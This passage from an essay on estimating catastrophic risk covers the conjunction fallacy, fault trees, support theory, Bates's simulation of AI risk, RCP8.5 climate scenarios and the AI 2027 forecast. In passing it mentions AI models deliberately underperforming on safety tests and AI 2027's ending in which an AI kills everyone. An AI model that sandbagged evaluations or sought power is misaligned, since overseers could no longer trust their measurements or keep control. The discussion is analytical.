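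A month-by-month story such as AI 2027 contains many causes of this kind, so readers may well find it more probable than a bare statement of how it ends. A reassuring story, in which engineers catch a dangerous system and governments then agree on strict rules, could have the same effect. Yudkowsky warned about this error in *Conjunction Fallacy*, where he asks how many details his readers' favorite futurists add to their predictions. He later warned about the opposite error, in which splitting an outcome into stages makes it look too unlikely.

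However, raising an estimate after reading a story is sometimes justified. The two groups in Istanbul had different information, since only one had been reminded that Russia might invade Poland. A forecaster who had overlooked that possibility could reasonably raise the estimate for a suspension. In that case, the lower estimate would be wrong because it left out a route. Someone who has just read an AI takeover story can allow for this by first estimating the chance of a takeover by any route, and then the chance of the route in the story, which should be no higher.

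### What people understand by "probable"

Some of the students may have taken "Linda is a bank teller" to mean that she is a bank teller and not a feminist. When Tversky and Kahneman changed the statement to say that she is a bank teller "whether or not" she is active in the feminist movement, 57 percent of a new group still rated the combination as more likely.

Or perhaps they took "probable" to mean something like "plausible", or asked themselves which statement described Linda better. To test this, Tversky and Kahneman offered students a bet that didn't mention probability. A die with four green faces and two red ones would be rolled 20 times, and students would win $25 if the sequence they had chosen appeared. Two of the options were red-green-red-red-red and the same sequence with an extra green at the start. The longer one can't appear without the shorter one, yet 65 percent of the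 125 students playing for real money chose it, apparently because it had a more typical share of greens.

The wording of the questions still matters. Students estimated what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were both over 55 and had had one. Although the first group includes the second, 65 percent of students gave the second a higher figure. Only 25 percent did so when the questions asked how many of 100 men belonged to each group. The rate fell to 11 percent among students who first estimated how many of the 100 men were over 55.

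Critics argue that many of the original errors were misunderstandings, because a question about numbers of people has fewer possible meanings than a question about probability. Tversky and Kahneman think that counting people makes it easier to see that one group is part of the other. The drop in errors fits both explanations, but counting doesn't always help. Some students estimated how many seven-letter words in four pages of a novel would end in "ing", and their median answer was 13.4. Others estimated how many seven-letter words would have "n" in the sixth position, and their median was 4.7, even though those words include all the ones ending in "ing".

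The misunderstandings therefore probably account for some of the errors but not all. Tversky and Kahneman designed their problems to produce this mistake, so the 85 percent figure is not an estimate of how often people make it in ordinary life. Statistical training helped in one version of the Linda problem, where 36 percent of graduate students who had taken several statistics courses got it wrong. But in problems about patients' symptoms, practicing physicians made the error 91 percent of the time on average, despite their medical training.

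### What people miss in an incomplete list

In 1978 Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein tested whether people notice what a list leaves out. They used a fault tree, a diagram that branches into the possible causes of a failure, for a car that won't start. The full tree had six main branches and a seventh called "all other problems". Some groups saw a version without three of the six main branches. Participants estimated how many of every 100 starting failures belonged under each branch they saw. Those who saw the shorter tree should have counted the missing causes under "all other problems".

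Slovic and colleagues report how far the estimates for "other" fell short:

| Group and missing branches | "Other", full tree | "Other", shorter tree | What it should have been |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students: starter, ignition, mischief | 7.8% | 14.0% | 46.8% |
| Students: battery, fuel, other engine problems | 7.8% | 22.7% | 61.1% |
| Mechanics: starter, ignition, mischief | 6.0% | 21.5% | 44.1% |

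The mechanics had about 15 years of experience on average, and Slovic and colleagues describe them as almost as insensitive to the missing branches as the students. In the table, they did a little better than that. With the same branches missing, the mechanics moved about 41 percent of those branches' share into "other", compared with 16 percent for the students. But only 29 mechanics took part, 16 of whom saw the shorter tree.

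In a second study, people who saw a shorter tree also judged starting failures less likely overall. The figures in the last column come from people who saw the full tree, not from repair records, so they show that the groups' answers were inconsistent but not which group was closer to the truth.

The inconsistency may arise because people can't think of the missing causes or are unsure which branch a cause belongs to. They may also trust whoever drew the tree to have included everything important, which would often be reasonable. *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees* (1994) tested all three explanations. It identified difficulty thinking of causes as a broad threat to likelihood estimates, and found that uncertainty about the branches added to the problem.

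Cappelen and colleagues suggested adding an "other" story to their four ways of surviving AI. The fault-tree results suggest that people would underestimate the probability of that story, and of an "other" entry in a list of dangers. If people mainly struggle to think of missing items, it would help to have someone write a separate list before seeing the first one.

### What happens when a danger is split into parts

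The designers of the car experiment also tried dividing one branch into two. The same set of problems then seemed to account for about 30 percent more failures. Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, explain effects like this by proposing that people assign probabilities to descriptions of events, so that two descriptions of the same event can get different probabilities. The judged probability of a hypothesis H against an alternative A is:

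P(H rather than A) = s(H) / (s(H) + s(A))

Support (s) is how strong the evidence for a description seems. "Death from a traffic accident, drowning, electrocution or any other accident" generally gets more support than "death from an accident", although both describe the same event.

Suppose someone gives 1 unit of support to an AI catastrophe and 9 to no catastrophe, so they judge the probability of catastrophe to be 10 percent. They then read an essay that splits the catastrophe into misuse, takeover and everything else, and they give each part 0.6 units. Their judged probability rises to 1.8/10.8, or about 17 percent. If the essay had instead split the no-catastrophe outcome into several stories, and raised its support from 9 to 14 units, the judged probability of catastrophe would have fallen to 1/15, or about 7 percent. These numbers are invented, but the experiments in *Support Theory*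 confirmed both effects.

Someone who judges a danger more likely once it is named might be reacting sensibly to a hint, since an author who names a danger probably thinks it matters. Tversky and Koehler tested this by asking people to take the last digit of their phone number and estimate what percentage of couples have that many children. The digit was arbitrary, so people had no reason to take it as a hint, but the estimates for the different digits still added up to more than 100 percent.

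In *The Relation between Probability and Evidence Judgment*, Idson, Krantz and colleagues found cases where people's estimates for the only two possibilities added up to more than 100 percent, and cases where they added up to less. This is a weakness in the theory, which implies that the two estimates will add up to exactly 100 percent. Someone who gives survival an 80 percent chance therefore might not give doom 20 percent if asked, so it is worth asking about both.

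Listing dangers can alarm people even when the aim is to reassure them. Slovic and colleagues imagine an engineer explaining why each way that nuclear waste could leak from a salt bed is improbable. The audience might think, "I didn't realize there were that many things that could go wrong."

This need not conflict with the marble bets, in which people underestimated the chance of at least one success. Bar-Hillel's subjects knew the chance of each draw and had to combine those chances, while people reading a list of dangers usually judge the chance of each danger themselves. A longer list can raise their overall estimate but still leave it too low, or it can make the estimate too high.

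### Whether staged estimates come out too low

Yudkowsky's argument that staged estimates come out too low depends partly on people's reluctance to give very high probabilities. Tversky and Kahneman reported some evidence for this in 1974. They gave people values for 24 quantities, such as the flying distance from New Delhi to Beijing, and asked for the odds that each value was higher than the true one. The answers were too close to even odds. Events that people gave an average chance of 34 percent happened 26 percent of the time, which means they gave the opposite events 66 percent when 74 percent would have been right. If someone made that error at each of ten stages, multiplying the estimates would give 1.6 percent instead of 4.9 percent.

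On other questions, people make the opposite error. Slovic and colleagues describe an experiment in which people chose the more common of two causes of death and gave the odds that they were right. When they gave odds of 100 to 1, or about 99 percent, they were right only 73 percent of the time. Ten stages at 99 percent multiply to about 90 percent, while ten at 73 percent multiply to about 4 percent, so someone this overconfident would make a long chain look far too likely. Judging whether a total is too low therefore requires knowing whether the person tends to be too cautious or too confident about each stage, not just how many stages there are.

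These experiments also don't test Yudkowsky's main explanation, that people don't update enough when they imagine the earlier stages happening. The flying distance to Beijing, for example, doesn't depend on the answers to earlier questions.

Estimating a chain as a whole can also be biased. According to Tversky and Kahneman's 1983 review of earlier studies, people generally give two events together a higher probability than the product of their own estimates for each event. The superforecasters who reviewed Carlsmith's argument also gave a higher overall estimate, at least twice what their stage estimates allowed. Unless the gap is just a result of how their answers were combined, either their stage estimates were too low, as Yudkowsky would expect, or their overall estimate was too high.

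Researchers could test this directly on AI by randomly assigning people to one of four formats: a bare description, a vivid story, a chain of ten stages or a list of paths. Everyone would estimate the probability of the same catastrophe by the same date. Large differences would show how much the format matters, but not which format gives the most accurate answer, because nobody knows the true probability.

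## Uncertainty about the numbers and about the argument itself

People usually end up with a single number for the risk of a catastrophe, whatever format they use to estimate it. Carlsmith, for example, multiplied the probabilities of the stages in his argument and got 5 percent. That number doesn't show how unsure he was about each stage, and it depends on the argument having the right stages. A range for each stage shows the uncertainty about the numbers, and a separate formula allows for the chance that the whole argument is wrong.

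### Ranges instead of single numbers

Suppose a catastrophe requires two stages, and someone thinks the probability of each could equally well be 10, 50 or 90 percent. If the two are independent, there are nine equally likely answers:

| | Second stage 10% | Second stage 50% | Second stage 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage 10% | 1% | 5% | 9% |
| First stage 50% | 5% | 25% | 45% |
| First stage 90% | 9% | 45% | 81% |

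The mean of the nine answers is 25 percent, but the median is 9 percent, because one low value makes the product low even when the other is high. The ratio of mean to median grows with the number of stages. With six stages like these, the mean is nearly eight times the median.

Using ranges hasn't changed the overall probability, since multiplying the two middle values also gives 25 percent. The ranges show how far that figure could move if someone learned more about the stages. The overall probability rises if a hidden factor links the stages, as in the example based on Trump's nomination. If the probabilities of both stages must be low, middling or high together, it is about 36 percent.

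For longer chains, researchers use Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer draws a random value for each stage, multiplies the values, and repeats this thousands of times. The ten-million-run climate ensemble applied a similar idea to emissions and the climate's response. For cyberattacks, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* has experts give a best guess for each quantity, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lies between them. Each simulated run takes all its values from one expert, which preserves any tendency for experts who are pessimistic about one step to be pessimistic about the others.

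The ranges still omit some sources of error. The methodology sets the probability of unlisted paths to zero for simplicity, and its developers expect it to underestimate the total when rare, extreme attacks cause much of the damage. They also warn that if safety tests fail to reveal what AI models can do, perhaps because a model deliberately underperforms, every estimate based on those tests will be too low. Widening the range for each step separately would not capture this shared error.

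### Bates's estimate of 1.6 percent

Alex Bates, who has a background in health economics and posts online as Froolow, used simulation in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* to argue that the risk is probably much lower than most people who worry about AI believe. Bates surveyed 42 people from online communities interested in AI risk. The questions followed Carlsmith's chain but dropped his 2070 deadline, assumed that somebody builds the AI, and excluded cases where people deliberately use it to cause a catastrophe. Multiplying the average answer for each stage gave a risk of 18.7 percent.

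Bates then ran 5,000 simulations, picking one respondent's answer at random for each stage, so a single run might combine one person's view of how hard alignment is with another's view of whether people could contain a dangerous system. Just over half of the runs gave a risk below 3 percent, while about 5 percent gave a risk of 50 percent or more. Bates's headline figure, a kind of average of all the runs, was 1.6 percent.

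The essay won a third prize in Open Philanthropy's 2023 contest on AI risk. Schukraft cautions in *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* that the judges did not endorse every argument and conclusion in the winning entries.

Readers objected to Bates's use of the geometric mean of odds as the average. To calculate it, Bates converted each of the 5,000 results to odds, multiplied the odds together, took the 5,000th root and converted that back to a probability. A few tiny results can lower this average a lot. The ordinary mean of the same runs was 9.65 percent.

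Bates described the runs as possible worlds. If each is equally likely to be ours, the probability of catastrophe is the ordinary mean of their risks. The 5 percent of runs with a risk of at least 50 percent contribute at least 2.5 percentage points to that mean, which is already more than 1.6. Some forecasters prefer the geometric mean, but they use it to combine several people's predictions of one event.

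Bates borrowed the simulation method from a 2018 paper by Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord about why people see no sign of aliens. If a coin toss decided whether there were 10 billion alien civilizations or none, the average would be 5 billion, but finding none would not be surprising. The comparison with aliens doesn't justify replacing 9.65 percent with 1.6 percent, because an average of possible probabilities is a probability, while the average number of civilizations is not the chance that any exist.

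Mixing different people's answers also lowered the result. When a reader asked about this, Bates recalculated with each person's answers kept together:

| | Ordinary mean | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|
| Answers mixed across people | 9.65% | 1.6% |
| Each person's answers kept together | 17.3% | 2.3% |

Mixing breaks up the consistently pessimistic sets of answers, which contribute most to the ordinary mean. The headline figure also depended heavily on a few very low answers, and it rose to about 7 percent when Bates dropped the highest and lowest 10 percent of answers at each stage.

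Bates replied that the spread matters more than any average, and compared the problem to buying a house in a neighborhood where a bad electrician wired some of the houses. Those houses each have a 50 percent chance of catching fire each year, and the others have a 1 percent chance. The buyer should find out who wired the house instead of preparing for an average risk. Similarly, Bates wanted more research on whether people could contain a misaligned AI, because the answer would best distinguish low-risk worlds from high-risk ones.

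That is good advice if the spread reflects discoverable facts. But the spread comes from disagreements among 42 people, and a respondent who says 50 percent might be unsure whether the right number is 1 or 99, or might think the outcome is as random as a coin flip. Research could settle the matter only for the first kind of respondent, and the survey doesn't distinguish between the two.

The claim that low-risk worlds are more likely also depends on there being a single chain of steps that leads to disaster. Suppose instead that survival requires two things to go right, and each could have a 10, 50 or 90 percent chance. The nine answers in the table are then chances of survival, so the median risk of catastrophe is 91 percent and the mean is 75 percent. High-risk worlds then look more likely, even though the inputs are just as vague. If other routes to catastrophe carried a 3 percent risk,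 no run could give a total risk below 3 percent.

Bates acknowledged that the essay barely tested the structure of the chain. In a later essay, Bates allowed for the possibility that researchers would solve alignment before a catastrophe could happen, which cut the estimated risk from 9.8 to 6.7 percent. Correcting the structure can therefore lower an estimate as well as raise it.

### Ignorance that a range may not capture

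Running a simulation requires specifying how likely each value in a range is, which may be more than anyone knows. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, illustrates this with a six-sided die of which you have seen only three faces, one with a star and two blank. The die has at least one star and at most four, so the probability of rolling a star could be anywhere from 1/6 to 4/6, though you might estimate it at 1/3. Lohn calls the lower bound the belief and the upper bound the plausibility.

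A person who puts the probability of an AI catastrophe at 25 percent could have strong evidence on both sides or almost none. In one of Lohn's examples, the belief (the weight of evidence for a catastrophe) is 0.1 percent and the plausibility (100 percent minus the weight of evidence against one) is 99.7 percent, which leaves 99.6 percent unknown. Lohn recommends asking experts separately how strong the evidence is for and against a catastrophe. Their answers would show how much of an estimate is guesswork, but a government would still have to decide what to do when almost everything is unknown.

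### When the argument may be unsound

A calculated risk is really the risk on the assumption that the argument behind it is sound, as Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, the overall probability is:

P(X) = P(X given A) × P(A) + P(X given not A) × P(not A)

Suppose a report puts the risk of a catastrophe at one in a billion. Its argument looks solid, so a reader gives it only a one in 1,000 chance of being flawed. If it is flawed, the reader thinks the risk is one in 1,000. For this reader, the chance that the argument is flawed and the catastrophe happens is one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure.

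Ord and colleagues apply the same doubt to their own paper. Even if there were a 90 percent chance that they were wrong and that readers should take such reports at face value, the estimate would still be about one in 10 million, 100 times the report's figure.

"Probing the Improbable" divides the ways an argument can fail into theory, model and calculation. Lord Kelvin's theory of how the Earth cooled led him to greatly underestimate the planet's age, because nobody yet knew about radioactive heating. In 1954 the designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test expected 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because their model left out a reaction involving one form of lithium. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric. In an argument like Carlsmith's, the arithmetic is easy to check, so most of the doubt concerns the theory (whether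 AI systems with very different goals would all seek power) and the model (whether the argument is divided into the right stages).

Ord and colleagues cite a study of biomedical papers to give a rough idea of how often arguments fail. The study estimated that journals would retract between 0.1 and 1 percent of papers if every journal received as much scrutiny as the top ones. The true rate of serious errors is probably higher, because many flawed papers are never retracted. Arguments about AI systems that don't exist yet probably fail even more often, but nobody has measured the rate.

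Finding a flaw in an argument doesn't necessarily mean the danger is greater. Physicists had calculated that a particle collider at Brookhaven, in New York, had less than a two in a billion chance per year of destroying the Earth by creating an exotic form of matter. After the collider had run for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed that the argument relied partly on the Earth's survival so far. That is weak evidence of safety, because nobody would be here to notice if the Earth had been destroyed. Their corrected estimate was lower, at less than one in a trillion per year.

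### Applying the formula to high and low estimates

Ord and colleagues concentrate on tiny risks, but they note that doubt about an argument lowers a very high estimate just as it raises a very low one. Suppose an argument implies a 95 percent chance of doom, a reader gives it a 30 percent chance of being sound, and the risk is 2 percent if it is unsound. The overall risk is 0.30 × 95 percent + 0.70 × 2 percent, or about 30 percent.

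The risk if the argument is unsound, P(X given not A), can be called the fallback risk. The table applies the same 30 percent chance of soundness to three estimates, the lowest of which is the smallest total from Carlsmith's reviewers:

| Estimate if the argument is sound | Overall risk with a 2% fallback | Overall risk with a 20% fallback |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 29.9% | 42.5% |
| 5% | 2.9% | 15.5% |
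| 0.00002% | 1.4% | 14.0% |

Doubt about an argument always moves its estimate toward the fallback risk, so the 5 percent estimate falls if the fallback is 2 percent and rises if it is 20 percent. Even a reader who gives every argument the same chance of being sound needs to choose a fallback to know which way an estimate should move.

The formula can also count the same doubt twice. Carlsmith's 5 percent already includes the chance that each premise is false, so unsoundness should cover only other errors, such as a missing route to catastrophe or a stage that isn't necessary. Likewise, someone who says 95 percent after allowing for the chance of being wrong has already made the adjustment.

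### What the fallback risk rests on

An argument can fail in many ways, and some of them leave most of the danger in place. If a dangerous AI couldn't take power by the route the argument describes but could by a similar one, the fallback risk would be almost as high as the original estimate. If the argument fails because AI never becomes capable enough to take power, the fallback risk would be close to zero for this kind of catastrophe. A reader has to average over all these possibilities, including some that nobody has thought of.

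The fallback also has to account for any other arguments for the same conclusion. Suppose a second, independent argument for a 95 percent risk also has a 30 percent chance of being sound, and the risk is 2 percent if both fail. The fallback for the first argument is then 29.9 percent instead of 2, and the overall risk rises to about 49 percent. Reassuring arguments can support each other in the same way. Ord and colleagues praise a safety study of the Large Hadron Collider for giving three successive reasons why black holes made there would be harmless, so that a flaw in one would not leave the conclusion unsupported. But arguments that share an assumption can all fail together if that assumption is wrong.

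People still differ over what to expect once they set the specific arguments aside. No technology has ever wiped out humanity, which suggests a low fallback risk. Someone more worried would answer that older technologies are weak evidence about AI, because nobody has ever built anything more capable than people at almost everything. Lohn cites a study in which a group of skeptics put the risk of an AI-caused existential catastrophe at 0.1 percent and a concerned group put it at 25 percent. Those were overall estimates, not fallback risks, but groups that far apart may well disagree about the fallback risk too.

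It may be impossible to settle on a number. Grossi (2025), in *What are the odds?*, considers a similar problem, the "other" category that Cappelen and colleagues suggested adding to their list of ways to survive AI. Giving it a 50 percent chance halves their moderate optimist's estimate of doom, from 6.25 to about 3.1 percent. But if "other" contains four separate ways, each with a 50 percent chance, the estimate falls to 0.39 percent. Grossi concludes there is no sensible basis for giving such a category a number or even a range. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* goes further and questions whether anyone has justified the specific estimates cited in policy debates.

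Ord and colleagues discuss the related worry that their method could forbid anything, since nobody can completely rule out that dropping a pencil will destroy the world. They answer that there is no plausible way for this to happen, and that not dropping the pencil seems just as likely to cause a disaster. Assigning a high fallback risk therefore requires some account of how the harm could happen. Researchers have proposed several such accounts for AI, though these may also be wrong.

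People who disagree about the fallback can still check how much it changes the result. If the argument has a 30 percent chance of being sound, raising the fallback from zero to 20 percent raises the overall probability only from 28.5 to 42.5 percent when the argument's estimate is 95 percent, but from practically zero to 14 percent when the estimate is 0.00002 percent. Anyone relying on a figure that small therefore needs a separate reason to think the fallback is small too.

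## How one scenario is chosen and what it is called

A reader can check every step of an argument, allow for the chance that the whole argument is unsound, and still be misled by the choice of scenario. Researchers and writers work out one of many possible futures in detail, and often more people hear the name they give it than read the details.

RCP8.5 was one of four pathways, but it got more than a quarter of the attention. Pielke (2026), in *How Climate Science Lost Its Way on Scenarios*, reports that it accounted for about a third of mentions of the RCPs in the IPCC's fifth assessment, more than half in the 2018 US climate assessment, and nearly 60 percent in an IPCC report on the oceans and ice. By 2026 researchers were publishing about 30 studies a day that used RCP8.5 or SSP5-8.5.

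### Why researchers kept using RCP8.5

Climate modelers choose a high-emissions scenario mainly because it makes the effect of greenhouse gases easier to detect. Weather varies at random, so each model run mixes that effect (the signal) with chance variation (the noise). Averaging several runs reduces the noise, but only by the square root of their number. If a milder scenario produces half the signal, modelers need four times as many runs to see the effect equally clearly, and each run takes a lot of computing time. *RCP 8.5 Is Fine, Actually*, a defense of the scenario by the Center for Progressive Reform, an advocacy group, adds that a strong signal makes it easier to identify models that run too hot or too cold.

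Gavin Schmidt gives two more examples. In its latest assessment, the IPCC described worlds 2, 3 and 4°C warmer by averaging the models at the point when each reached that temperature. Only SSP5-8.5 took enough models to 3 or 4°C. Researchers also found that, even under RCP8.5, none of their models simulated the Greenland ice sheet melting as fast as it actually did. Schmidt argues that when a model responds too weakly, too much forcing might give a more realistic answer. This is a makeshift fix, though, because nobody knows whether the two errors cancel.

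Researchers also wanted to compare new results with old ones. O'Neill (2016), in *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project (ScenarioMIP) for CMIP6*, set out the plan for the previous round of modeling, which updated all four RCPs and added four new pathways. The plan called for every modeling center to run at least four scenarios. Centers that couldn't run four were to start with SSP5-8.5, so a center that could run only one would run the most extreme scenario.

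Poor communication between energy modelers and the people using the RCPs made things worse, and the IPCC may have added to the confusion. In *How Climate Change Became Apocalyptic*, Pielke compares two IPCC documents. In the report of a 2007 workshop, annual carbon dioxide emissions in 2100 without climate policy ranged from about 20 to 100 billion tons, a range that included RCP4.5, RCP6.0 and RCP8.5. In the fifth assessment, the range began at about 50 billion tons, and RCP4.5 and RCP6.0 appeared only as results of climate policy. Pielke couldn't find out why the lower no-policy scenarios had disappeared, and invited the people involved to explain.

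Schmidt also blames slow updating. New pathways seem to take a decade to produce, and he thinks researchers could update them every year if funders made it a priority. Meanwhile, consultants and banks have used the old ones as predictions. Some senior scientists were also slow to stop calling RCP8.5 business as usual. In *How Groupthink, Misinformation, And Lack Of Self-Correction Undermined Climate Science*, Heins reproduces a reply to Pielke and Ritchie from Chris Field, who had helped lead the fifth assessment, and Marcia McNutt, president of the US National Academy of Sciences. They wrote that RCP8.5 "has long been described" as a business-as-usual pathway without climate policies, and that this "remains 100% accurate", but long use doesn't make a description right.

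The remaining explanation is advocacy. Pielke and Ritchie, citing a 2012 review that Detlef van Vuuren helped write, report that some environmental groups objected to the scenarios the IPCC published in 2000. Emissions fell without any climate policy in a few of them, which the groups said might weaken the case for such a policy. A clearer example is Risky Business, a project on the economic cost of climate change in the United States. According to Heins, in *Climate Cooking*, Tom Steyer, Michael Bloomberg and Henry Paulson each gave it $500,000, and it aimed to make the threat "feel real, immediate and potentially devastating to the business world". The project centered its analysis on RCP8.5, which it called the scenario closest to business as usual.

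### Telling habit from motive

Nobody can directly observe why designers chose a scenario, but what they wrote before the dispute can help show whether they acted from habit or from a motive. In *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project (ScenarioMIP) for CMIP6 Response to Review Comments* (2016), O'Neill's team replied to an anonymous referee who worried that the very high scenarios would suggest scientists expected the Paris climate agreement to fail. The team answered that several projects needed a strong signal, that studies of avoided damage needed a future without climate policy for comparison, and that abandoning the old levels would waste the research based on them. The team gave these reasons a year before Ritchie and Dowlatabadi's paper on coal and four years before the exchange in *Nature*, so it can't have invented them for that dispute.

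The team's other choices also look more like habit than an attempt to frighten people. It kept the low and middle levels along with the high one, and added a pathway with even less warming than RCP2.6.

A third kind of evidence is whether the stated reason for choosing a scenario fits how it is used. Risky Business told companies what to expect, and a strong signal in model runs did not help with that. A reader of Pielke's 2023 essay describes a talk that used RCP8.5 temperatures to recommend trees for California cities. When the reader questioned the scenario, the speaker replied that it showed what would happen without changes. The speaker may have been sincere, but had no technical reason for the choice.

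Pielke, one of the harshest critics of RCP8.5, has no evidence that the IPCC's participants exaggerated on purpose and thinks it unlikely. But he does see a political element in the continued support for RCP8.5 by 2023. Schmidt is less charitable about the critics, and calls the story that scientists had just admitted an error "bad faith BS". Still, the two agree on more than their tone suggests. When Schmidt wrote that even the harshest critics accept the technical uses of RCP8.5, Pielke replied in the comments that extreme scenarios have plenty of legitimate uses.

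Incentives can also distort a whole field without anyone intending it. Pielke notes that RCP8.5 produced the striking results that journal editors and reporters like. Suppose half of all studies use a high scenario and half a moderate one, and reporters cover 40 percent of the high-scenario studies and 10 percent of the moderate ones. Four out of five studies in the news will use the high scenario, even if every researcher chose carefully and every reporter was accurate.

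### AI 2027 and the year in its title

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, April 2025) is a detailed story about a fictional American company, OpenBrain, that uses AI agents to speed up its own research. By March 2027 its AI can do any coding task as well as the company's best engineer, and by September AI does all of its research. China is racing to catch up, and a small committee of officials and executives must decide whether to slow down. In one ending the committee presses on, and the AI kills everyone. In the other it slows down and puts more work into alignment, and humanity survives, with power concentrated among those who control the AI.

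The lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, is a former OpenAI researcher. In 2021 he wrote a shorter scenario in which he correctly predicted, among other things, broad controls on AI chip exports and training runs costing $100 million. For *AI 2027*, his team ran about 25 tabletop exercises and got comments from more than 100 people. The blogger Scott Alexander rewrote the text to make it more engaging, though in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* he takes no credit for the forecast.

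"AI 2027" calls its story a "best guess" and aims for "predictive accuracy". It also describes the story as one of many possible futures, and Kokotajlo introduced it as highly uncertain. It is therefore a forecast of some kind, which RCP8.5 was not designed to be. The title still misled people, because the authors considered 2027 the single most likely year for AGI but thought AGI was more likely to arrive after that year.

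This is consistent, and it is common when the possible dates stretch far into the future. Suppose someone gives AGI a 10 percent chance of arriving in 2026, 20 percent in 2027, 15 percent in 2028, 10 percent in 2029, and 45 percent later or never. The most likely year is 2027, but there is a 70 percent chance that AGI doesn't arrive by the end of that year. The median, the year when the cumulative chance passes 50 percent, is 2029. A story in which AGI arrives in 2027 uses this person's best single guess, but its date is still probably wrong, and its other details could be wrong too.

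A reader commenting on the blog of Kokotajlo's team, the AI Futures Project, accused him of telling everyone that they had a year or two left. Kokotajlo called this uncharitable and said that his own median had been 2028, and that Eli Lifland's had been 2030 or 2032, as far as he remembered. The reader replied that 2027 had become the team's claim to fame, and suggested putting the current forecast on the front page. In November 2025 the authors added a note near the top of the scenario saying that 2027 had been their most likely year and that their medians were somewhat later. The misunderstanding was easy to foresee, since far more people will see a title than a note about medians.

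### How people read it

Vice President JD Vance told the *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat that he had read the scenario. Douthat asked whether the US government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause. His answer is weak evidence about the scenario's influence, since he may have worried about China long before he read it. Some readers still took it as proof that the story had made him fear China more than AI, while others were encouraged that a vice president would consider a pause at all.

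Reviewers disagreed about what kind of document *AI 2027* was. Inference Magazine's review, also titled *AI 2027*, recommends reading the scenario both as a forecast and as speculative fiction. A comment on the AI Futures Project's blog collects other reactions. The economist Tyler Cowen thought the authors should have submitted the work to a journal, while the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argued that the public debate was the peer review. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called the scenario a narrative masquerading as a forecast.

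### The argument over the timeline

Inference Magazine's reviewer expects rapid progress too, and agrees that companies are on course to build AI that codes better than people. The main objections are to the speed, and they concern separate steps of the calculation:

- The authors extended scores on a test of AI engineering along an S-shaped curve. That shape came from older models and multiple-choice tests, and may not suit agents that learn by trial and error.
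- They assumed that the length of task AI can handle would grow faster and faster, from 4 hours to 2 years and 7 months in the course of 2026. At the time, measurements showed it doubling every seven months.
- Their story has exact dates, but their estimates had wide ranges. Lifland's 80 percent range for making the AI coder cheap and fast enough ran from one month to four years.
- They had the leading company earning revenue in 2027 that OpenAI itself didn't expect until 2029. Without that income, a company would have less to spend on research.

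The most important objection is to AI 2027's forecast that, after March 2027, the 200,000 copies of OpenBrain's AI coder will make research five times as fast. The reviewer argues that researchers already have more ideas than they have the computing power to test, and so expects research to go only 1.2 to 3 times as fast.

This disagreement changes the dates less than one might expect. In the forecast, the next milestone, an AI as good as the best human researchers, arrives four months later, in July 2027. At five times normal speed, those four months produce 20 months' worth of ordinary research. The same work would take until about October 2027 at three times normal speed, and until about August 2028 at 1.2 times. But the later milestones depend on further speedups, of 25 times and then 250 times, so the delays would accumulate.

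The reviewer also suspected "backwards rationalisation", meaning that the authors started from the outcome they expected and then found steps that led to it. One of the authors had called the scenario conservative, which the reviewer found hard to reconcile with its assumptions. The authors say they wrote one period at a time without aiming at an ending, then threw the draft away and repeated the process. Outsiders can check the published curves and speedups, but they can't check this account of how the scenario was written.

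### Revisions, and what had happened by late 2026

The authors have since moved their forecasts later and then earlier. By the end of 2025, Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder", the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for that work, was late 2029. His median for AGI, which should come after the automated coder, had been 2028, so his forecast had moved later by a year or more. In April 2026, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved his automated coder median earlier, to mid-2028, and Lifland's estimate changed by a similar amount.

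Later that year, the team judged in its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that events were moving about 70 to 90 percent as fast as in the scenario. If that pace continued, the AI coder that the scenario places in March 2027 would arrive between about May 2027 and the end of that year. The team also clarified that its forecasts assume companies go as fast as is technically feasible. A new law, a shortage of money or a voluntary pause could therefore delay the predicted events without showing that the model was wrong.

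Several of the scenario's predictions for 2025 and 2026 can now be checked. In the scenario, the best coding agents score 85 percent on SWE-bench Verified, a test of real programming problems, by mid-2025. The best scores that summer were about 75 percent. The scenario also has the company's researchers managing teams of AI agents by January 2027, which is close to what happened. *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (Infobae, 2026) reports that Anthropic's engineers increasingly direct and review their AI's work instead of writing code line by line.

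The authors also expected AI to be doubling the pace of OpenBrain's algorithmic progress by about then. METR, an independent evaluator, estimated in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR attributed most of the speedup to AI's help with the research. METR's measure differs in that it also includes the effect of more computing power, but the match is impressive for a prediction made in early 2025.

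Task length fits much less well. At 2,000 working hours a year, going from tasks of 4 hours to tasks of 2 years and 7 months would take about ten doublings, or one every five weeks. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) found that task length doubled about every 3.6 months, and public models reached at most 27 hours. The comparison is rough because companies have stronger unreleased models. Still, progress was faster than the seven-month trend the reviewer had trusted and much slower than the authors' curve.

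Their social and political predictions did worse. The scenario has the stock market rising 30 percent in 2026. Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens* (2026) reported the technology-heavy Nasdaq at 24,187 on December 4, only about 4 percent above its level at the start of the year. The scenario also has the Chinese government starting to merge the country's AI researchers into one collective in mid-2026, but in November, Bloomberg's *Alibaba Unveils New Flagship AI Model in Riposte to US Rivals* described Alibaba still launching a model of its own.

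None of this tests the takeover, which comes later in the story. The authors considered their forecast through 2026 much better grounded than the rest because it mostly extended existing trends. A reader impressed by the predictions about coding should consider fast progress more likely, but has learned much less about whether an advanced AI would kill people.

### Several futures instead of one

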